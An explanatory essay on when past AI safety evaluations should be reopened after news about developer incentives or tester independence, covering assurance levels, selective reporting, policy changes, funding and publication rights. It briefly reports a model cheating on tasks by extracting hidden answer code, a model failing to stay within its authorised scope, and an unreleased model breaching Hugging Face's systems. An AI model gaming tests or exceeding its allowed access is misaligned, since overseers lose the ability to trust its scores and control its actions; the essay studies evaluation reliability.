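# Reassessing Deployed AI Systems When Developer Incentives or Tester Independence Change

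## What does an AI evaluation take on trust?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that ends in a stated conclusion, such as that a chatbot gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers rely on these conclusions to decide whether to release a system, and customers and governments rely on them to decide whether to keep using it. Few of these people can repeat the test, so their trust in the result depends partly on who ran it, who paid for it, what the developer let the tester see and publish, and what the developer stood to gain from the result. Information about these conditions may emerge only after the system is in wide use, and someone then has to decide whether the result still holds.

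### Who tests, and what a result decides

In a typical evaluation, researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or acting outside the assigned task.

Developers test their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and the safeguards around it. These teams know the system better than any outsider, but they also have a greater stake in a good result. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made both points in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a longer report. It said that a company's own assessment benefits from access to the relevant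 material, but warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It wanted both internal and independent testing.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's system or reviews its safety claims. Several are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, asks some companies to cover the cost of the work and discloses in its public reports whether it took money. Commercial firms have also entered the field. NPR reports that Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in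 September 2026. Governments run their own institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links those of nine countries and the European Union.

A tester is independent if it has no ownership, payment, business or access ties that could influence its methods or findings. Hardly any of these organisations is fully independent by that definition, because an outsider generally needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

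Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third-party evaluators have typically tested checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an API, which lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. An embedded evaluator is a third party who instead works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. METR piloted this arrangement in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

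The public usually learns the results from a system card, a report that developers often publish alongside a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a result informs a decision. Under OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed this threshold. Even so, it released the model on September 3, 2026, with stronger protections that included automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The finding determined which safeguards Astra needed, and the case for keeping it in use now depends on those safeguards staying on.

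### One sample conclusion, taken apart

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an outside audit of a developer deserves. In its sample conclusion for the lowest level, an auditor who has tested a system through an API for three weeks writes, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." A customer will tend to read this careful wording as "this product is no use to hackers", but that conclusion follows only if at least six further things are true.

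An evaluation assumes that the version tested is the version in use. SecureBio tested a "representative launch candidate" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" variant, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but neither description guarantees that customers later received the same system. Even an identical checkpoint can behave differently once the developer connects a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They expect auditors to check that the tested and deployed systems match, but only from the second level up.

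Anyone relying on an AI evaluation trusts that the elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and if it is half-hearted, a capable model can score as low as a weak one. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it estimated a "time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human that long. METR then checked whether it might have underestimated the model. It tried other software frameworks for running the model, which seemed to do worse, and dropped seven tasks it had found to be faulty, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Checks like these take time, and a finding of "no evidence" is much weaker after four days of testing than after a month. Testers often have little time. SecureBio ended up with four business days on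 Astra before release, NPR reports, although 20 or more are often necessary according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

An evaluation is reliable only if its test items have not leaked. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a leak can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model trained on the exercises may solve them from memory. But a developer that has seen the exercises could also train the model to refuse or fail them, and three weeks of testing would then find no dangerous capabilities. SecureBio guards against leaks by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. It also plants canary strings (distinctive marker text) in its evaluations and checks whether tasks have leaked into the public domain.

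Readers of an evaluation trust the tester to have reported all the relevant runs. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. If it had published only one, the report would have misled readers even if every word was accurate.

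Readers of an evaluation trust that the tester was free to publish its findings. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such a right matters even if the developer never uses it, because a reader who sees no warning cannot tell whether the tester had none to give or the developer blocked it. SecureBio has stricter rules, under which developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

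Finally, an evaluation depends on the developer having told the tester the truth. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table of the assurances it had received from OpenAI. Among other things, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it assumed these statements were true and had not independently verified them. METR deserves some credit for publishing them, since system cards often leave out methodological detail altogether, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

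These six assumptions are connected because several can depend on the developer's word. An outside tester working through an API learns from the developer which version it is testing, whether better elicitation methods exist, and often whether the test items appeared in the training data. If the developer's information is unreliable, those assumptions fail together. Developer incentives therefore matter when interpreting a result, even if an outsider did the testing. These incentives are whatever a developer gains or loses from a given test result, from its publication, or from keeping its safety promises.

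### The four AI Assurance Levels

More access lets an auditor replace trust with checking, though never completely. Brundage and colleagues set out what remains at each level.

| Level | The audit | Sample conclusion, in brief | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and a little non-public information | No evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements, largely at face value |
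| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access, internal documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
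| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complied with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or has found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit may miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, systems the company never mentioned, and anything the company intentionally conceals. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss sophisticated fraud. Only the top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and neither was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Higher levels also require the auditor to be more independent. AAL-1 requires only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, while AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited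 company.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so most published conclusions about systems now in use are at or below that level. The embedded assessments of 2026 go deeper in places, but they have been short and narrow. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating a security incident, they could not query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls independent evaluations a snapshot and considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. The results are still useful, but much of their credibility depends on facts about the tester and the developer that can turn out to be wrong or stop being true.

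### When the facts change afterwards

A system can change after its evaluation. If the developer retrains it or gives it new tools, the old result describes a product no longer in use, and the sensible response is to test the new one. What people know about the evidence can also change while the system stays the same. The change log of the Astra card has entries of both sorts. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the same day, although Astra itself had not changed, OpenAI revised its scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

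Like a corrected score, news about a tester's independence or a developer's incentives doesn't change the system, but it changes the reasons for believing earlier reports about it. Such news calls for reopening the evaluation, which means formally examining whether it still supports its conclusion, but only if the news is material, meaning that it could change a decision that relies on the evaluation. Reopening may include a re-test, in which someone tests the system again, or it may only require reviewing the old data or the old contract. A corrected health score could well be material to a hospital choosing a model but irrelevant to a bank.

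The timing of the underlying fact also matters. Suppose a small testing organisation examines a model in March and reports no serious biological risk, and in October a journalist discovers that the lead tester owned shares in the developer all along. This is late disclosure, because the fact was already true when the organisation ran the test but became known only afterwards. Suppose instead that the lead tester owned no shares, and the developer bought the testing organisation in October. This is a later change, because the purchase happened after the test.

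The hidden shares could have influenced everything the tester did in March, from the choice of prompts to the wording of the summary, so a reviewer has to go back over that work. The purchase came seven months after the tester finished the measurements, so it could not have affected them. If the two sides were already discussing a sale in March, however, the prospect may well have softened the report. Such discussions count as late disclosure because they took place at the time of the test but came out afterward. News of a purchase is therefore a good reason to ask what the parties were talking about during the test.

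Many conclusions combine a measurement with an expectation about how people will behave afterwards, so a later change can undermine a conclusion by breaking a promise it relied on. METR judged the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successors to be low over the next six months, relying in part on an assurance that OpenAI did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If OpenAI had dropped that oversight in the fourth month, METR's judgement would have had less support, even though the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would still have been valid.

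The same holds for Astra. OpenAI says that it monitors all outside customers' use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", which gives it a continuing incentive to monitor less. If it did, the results in the card would be no less accurate, but they would no longer describe the conditions under which OpenAI had thought the model fit to release. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when such a condition fails. In the invented case, suppose the testing organisation had agreed in March to re-check the model every quarter. After October, its March figures would be no less reliable, but the developer would own the organisation doing the re-checking.

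## How can a developer's incentives undermine a past result?

A developer can influence a result without bribing its tester. It chooses which version of the system to submit, how much time and effort go into testing, which runs to report, and whether to keep up the safeguards it promised. Hiring an outside tester narrows these choices but doesn't remove them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If readers later learn that a developer had more at stake than they knew, a reviewer would look for the effect in these choices.

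### What the developer decides

A developer's incentives can affect which version of a model it submits for testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers looking for dangerous capabilities should use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with its most capable settings and the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker might get that far. A developer that submitted its ordinary version, which does refuse, would get a lower dangerous-capability score and could still truthfully call that version the release candidate. On a benchmark that customers use to compare products, a developer is tempted to submit something better than its product, as Meta did when it entered a special version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard.

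The developer also decides which systems need testing. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders settles ambiguous cases. Once OpenAI has placed a model below its "High" threshold, any models it fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains to imitate a larger model) from that one ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a big jump in capability. One low score can therefore cover many later models, and a reviewer who reopens it has to ask about all of them.

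Time and elicitation are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that competition pushes companies to release quickly and aim for top scores on existing benchmarks rather than evaluate thoroughly. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* relays reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Such reports are too vague to justify reopening any particular result unless they give the number of days for a named model, such as the four business days SecureBio had with Astra.

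The last choice comes after release. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also committed either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described there or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A customer relying on one of those safeguards could therefore learn of a change months after Anthropic made it.

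### Which way the pull runs

A developer benefits from high scores on coding or mathematics, which help sell a model, and from low scores on bioweapons or hacking, which help avoid restrictions on it. Vadlamani and colleagues mention an older example of each incentive. In the 1990s, the software firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of gaming CaffeineMark, a speed test for Java software, where a high score was good for business. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests, where a low reading kept the cars legal.

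The same company can therefore want thorough elicitation in a coding test and weak elicitation in a hazard test. Readers who learn something new about its incentives should suspect that its coding scores are too high or its hazard scores are too low.

Even that prediction can fail, because a dangerous ability may also be valuable. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The result a developer wants from a hazard test depends a good deal on what a bad result would require it to do.

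### Publishing one run out of ten

Suppose a model's true success rate on a test of dangerous capabilities is 20%, and its developer treats any score of 15% or more as a warning. Scores vary by chance from run to run, with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of 4 percentage points, roughly what a test of 100 tasks would produce. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score, that score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 6 points, too low. Readers would then see a score of about 14% and no warning.

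The figure of 1.54 is the average distance from the centre of the most extreme of ten independent draws, in a chosen direction, from a bell curve. For *n* runs the shift, in standard errors, is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one run lands there and the other n − 1 fall short of it. It gives 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats.

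A 6-point shift can affect a pass-or-fail decision more than its size may suggest. A single run of this test would fall below the 15% line about 11% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten runs would is 1 − 0.894¹⁰, or about 67%. If the developer had averaged all ten runs, the standard error would have dropped to about 1.3 points and the result would almost certainly have triggered the warning.

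Repeating the exercise wouldn't expose it either. The lowest of ten scores varies less between batches than a single score does between runs (its standard deviation is about 0.59 standard errors), so a developer that repeated the exercise would probably publish two similar numbers, which readers might take for confirmation.

The calculation assumes that the runs differ only by chance. If they also differ in prompts, tools or scoring rules, the range of results to choose from can be far wider. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

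If a developer runs a test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, a reader who knows this can correct most of the bias by adding the 6 points back. The harm comes from hiding the number of runs. If a former employee reveals that number a year later, this is late disclosure, and reopening the evaluation may require only the other nine results.

### When silence is bad news

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom gave a well-known argument that hiding results should not work. In his model, a seller can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. A sceptical buyer assumes the seller would have mentioned anything favourable, and so takes silence as a sign of the worst.

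An example with five developers shows why the seller ends up disclosing its result. Their models succeed at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tasks in a hazard test. If none of them publishes, readers assume each model scores the average, 30%. That makes the developers at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the remaining three is 40%, which gives the developer at 30% a reason to publish too. The average then rises to 45%, and the developer at 40% publishes. Only the developer at 50% stays silent, and readers can infer that its result is the worst.

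The argument fails when readers do not know what the developer tested. Suppose five more developers never ran the test, and their models would also have averaged 30%. The developers at 10%, 20% and 30% still publish. The silent group is now the five untested models and the two worst ones, which together average about 34%. The developers of the two most dangerous models, at 40% and 50%, do better by staying silent because readers cannot tell them apart from the developers that never ran the test.

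AI evaluations also fail to meet Milgrom's conditions in other ways. He assumed that buyers could trust whatever the seller revealed, whereas METR had to take OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as true. A developer may also have a good reason to withhold a result, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Many customers never notice that a result is missing. Buyers also have to know which results the seller would want to show, which is not obvious when an alarming cyber score can also attract business.

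The argument can apply again if outsiders later learn that the developer ran a test and chose not to publish the result. They can no longer explain the silence by supposing that the developer never tested, so the silence becomes evidence that the result was unfavorable. The developer may still have had innocent reasons for not publishing, but outsiders can now fairly ask for them.

### Commitments that changed

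On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, with version 3.0. It had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

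Anthropic still committed to delaying a model in two situations. In the first, it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model, but could not yet make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk. In the second, it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors could make such a case, and its own protections fell short of theirs. It also kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, which include filters on chemical and biological weapons requests and security against theft of the model.

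People disagree about how much anyone could have relied on the old pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke important promises on which people had relied. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the promise was conditional in principle because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, but they concede that Anthropic let many people believe the commitment was binding.

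The February 2026 change therefore removed some of the support for any outside assessment that counted on Anthropic to stop before a dangerous threshold, but not for one that relied on measured capabilities or the ASL-3 protections. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for the new policy was that the old one gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive applied to every finding between September 2023 and February 2026 that a model fell short of a threshold.

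There is some evidence that Anthropic resisted the temptation. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company applied stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. I think an expensive precaution is better evidence than a statement of good intentions, but it does not show how Anthropic judged each earlier model.

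A reviewer also needs to find the right edition of the policy, which Anthropic had revised four more times by July 8, 2026. This is easier for the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's separate list of safety goals, because *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

OpenAI's framework could allow it to loosen its safeguards in response to a competitor. Under the version of April 15, 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

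If OpenAI uses this clause to relax its safeguards, that would be a reason to reopen any conclusion that a model was safe to release because of those safeguards. The clause's existence alone is not a reason to reopen a conclusion. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge such a change publicly, so outsiders should be able to date it if OpenAI keeps that promise.

OpenAI may not keep the clause in that form. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The wording matters for Astra in particular because the 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anyone checking whether the September release followed the framework would have to find out which version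 applied that day and whether OpenAI had specified those safeguards.

### Shares and share prices

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion, including a private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders sold over 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the $83 issue price. They still held a combined stake of about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion according to a Reuters calculation cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI may follow with a listing as early as 2027, according to The Paypers.

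As with the purchase of a tester, the results most open to question are those from the months before the listing, when the company knew that a bad finding could lower the price of the shares it was preparing to sell. The founders already had a financial interest in good results because they owned stakes in the company, though the listing increased that interest. The listing also gave the company a reason to be candid, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about a serious risk.

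Safety can also be commercially useful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in a practice after losing candidates over it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a strong incentive to describe it this way, but the mechanism is believable. Because it rewards developers for appearing careful, it sometimes leads them to be careful, but sometimes leads them to publish only the test runs with reassuring results.

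### Two costly delays

To conclude that anyone distorted a result, a reviewer needs evidence from a decision the developer controlled, such as an unreported run, a weaker test version or a disabled safeguard. A motive alone is not enough, and developers sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI was courting investors that autumn and had reason to want a new flagship, but it still acted on unfavourable results from its own tests.

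The case is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win, but it is limited evidence about other results. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another incident so soon would have been damaging, so the cautious choice may also have been the self-interested one. Known cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears when a developer cancels a release but may never hear when it overrules a bad result.

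A second case came on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's listing. To work on security and alignment, Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks or more, and it might wait longer if its progress by January fell short. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise went against the assumption that shareholders would punish a delay, but it covers only one morning, and unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price.

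## How can a tester's independence change after a report?

An outside tester can lose its independence long after it publishes a result. The developer may buy the tester, give it other work or hire its lead researcher. Readers may also learn that such a tie already existed during the test. Each kind of tie gives the developer influence over a different part of the work, so a reviewer has to establish when the tie began and what it could have affected.

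### What evaluators ask for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They want developers to use evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment or reward tied to their findings. They want several evaluator organisations to work inside each developer and be free to say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, methods and terms of access after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. They should not lose funding or face a retaliatory lawsuit because of an unflattering finding. They should have the same access as the developer's senior risk staff.

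These conditions leave large gaps. They rule out payment that depends on the findings but set no limit on a flat fee. They also allow redactions to protect intellectual property, which in AI often overlaps with evidence about risk. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio and other evaluators that would benefit from the proposed access, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

The signatories point to AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms, and cite METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit Transluce as early adopters. A standard like this is useful when someone reopens a result, because a reviewer can check a newly discovered contract against the specific terms the tester committed to. If the tester said only that it was "independent", people can argue for months about whether the contract matters.

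### Buying the tester and its questions

An owner can set a tester's budget, replace its managers and choose its next project. A developer that bought its tester would also control the records of past tests, including the transcripts and scoring notes that a reviewer would need to check the scores. A later change of ownership can therefore make an unchanged result harder to verify, unless someone else has a copy of the records.

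The developer would also acquire the tester's private test items. If it trained its next model or an update to the current one on them, a re-test with the same items would be less trustworthy than the original test. Anyone reassessing an old result after such a purchase should therefore be wary of just rerunning the old test.

A developer can own test questions without owning the tester, usually because it paid for the questions, as OpenAI did for much of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Ownership may let the developer see the questions before its model is tested and decide which competitors can use them. If the ownership becomes known only after scores are published, that is late disclosure, and it gives readers reason to doubt all the scores, including the first.

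On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*. Six weeks later, Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about having it work as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

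If those discussions lead to an evaluation, readers will have known about Nvidia's purchase from the start and can weigh it when the result appears. For anything Hugging Face published about AI models before September, the purchase is a later change, and it would help to know when the sale talks began. Nvidia is mainly a supplier to AI developers, so the Forum's ban on ownership by "frontier AI companies" may not cover it. But Nvidia sells more chips when developers expand, so it has a reason to prefer findings that let them expand.

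### Who pays, and how large a share

A developer that pays for an evaluation can influence how long it lasts, what it covers and whether the tester gets another contract. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields use thresholds of 10% or 15% for the share of an auditor's income that comes from a single client. Evaluators of frontier AI would find it hard to stay below either threshold because they have so few possible clients.

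Suppose five developers pay an evaluator equal fees and it has no other income. Each supplies 20% of the evaluator's income. To bring each developer's share below 15%, the evaluator would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere, and to bring it below 10%, more than half.

A client's share of an evaluator's income can also rise without anyone signing a new contract. An evaluator with seven equal clients gets about 14% of its income from each, but if two leave, the remaining five supply 20% each. This doesn't affect tests the evaluator has already finished, but it matters if a customer is counting on the same evaluator to re-check the system next quarter.

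The calculation also depends on whose income the reviewer counts. A $30 million fee is 0.06% of the income of a consulting firm that earns $50 billion a year. If a specialist unit with an income of $100 million does the work, the same fee is 30% of the unit's income, and the unit's managers would have to report any bad results. A reviewer should calculate both percentages.

This issue arises in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That sum is not a fee and does not show how much Faculty will earn from Anthropic. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*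 reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly for now but would prefer long-term government or pooled funding.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool, the AI Assessment Fund, that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would bring in its founding members to provide the first money. This would weaken the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's finding, but all developers would still share an interest in mild findings, particularly if they also chose which evaluators received the money.

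METR relies on donations rather than fees. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. To apply a 10% threshold to METR, a reviewer would need to know what its free use of developers' models would have cost.

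### Evaluator and business partner

A business relationship outside the evaluation can matter more than the fee, because the tester may have much more money at stake in it. Accenture was already a major partner of Anthropic when the two announced the evaluation work. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's family of models (Anthropic, 2025). They also launched a joint product for companies that want to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products. Accenture now advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic.

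Faculty would therefore be testing the safeguards of models that the rest of the firm sells to clients. If its testers found that Claude was easy to misuse, their colleagues in the business group would find it harder to sell. The arrangement appears to fail the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, which the Forum published the same day Anthropic announced the partnership.

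In Accenture's favour, the evaluation agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers too. It had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it does not depend on Anthropic alone. Accenture also has a reputation to protect, since its clients would blame it if a system it had recommended caused serious harm. But the two developers' influence doesn't cancel out, because a finding that AI agents in general are not ready for use in banks or hospitals would hurt both partnerships.

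Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic's announcement acknowledged the weakest part of the arrangement, which is that funding should come from elsewhere. The two companies' commercial partnership had already been public for nine months, so it cannot emerge later as an undisclosed tie in Faculty's first evaluation. Its growth, however, could later change Faculty's independence. Anyone who plans to rely on Faculty's findings for several years should record how much business the two companies were doing at the time of the test, because a modest tie may have become a large one by the next test.

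### Shares, jobs and friendships

An individual tester can also acquire a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule became harder to enforce after Anthropic listed its shares in November. Few outsiders could own shares before then, but now anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, including a tester who signed a declaration of no interest in October. A tester who knows of an unpublished finding could also profit by trading on it.

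If a tester finishes an evaluation in September and buys shares in the developer in December, the purchase is no reason to doubt the evaluation. It matters, though, if the same tester decides in January whether a new incident justifies reopening that evaluation.

Dates matter for job moves too. If a lead tester evaluates a developer's model in March and joins the developer in June, the hope of a job might have affected the evaluation, although the move came too late to do so. A reviewer should ask when the tester and developer first discussed the job and whether the tester's employer knew. Developers often pay partly in shares, so a job offer can create a financial interest before the tester leaves the testing organisation.

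SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that friendships also affect a tester's independence. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

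The comparison is a fair criticism of how small this field is, but it is less helpful for deciding which results to reopen. METR published the information itself, so there was no late disclosure, and a general atmosphere of friendship doesn't show which choices in a test to recheck. By contrast, if a reviewer learned that the person who scored a model's answers lived with the person who had trained it, the reviewer could ask someone else to score the answers again.

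### The dispute over publication rights

A developer that controls publication can influence the reported result even if the tester did the work perfectly. In an October 2026 article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings without strict editorial control by developers, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The sources said both companies were still seeking such control on October 5. By October 8, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

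The companies were worried that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar people embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Having employees watch could do a lot of harm to an evaluation, because an employee with doubts about a safeguard is unlikely to voice them in front of a colleague. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

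Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

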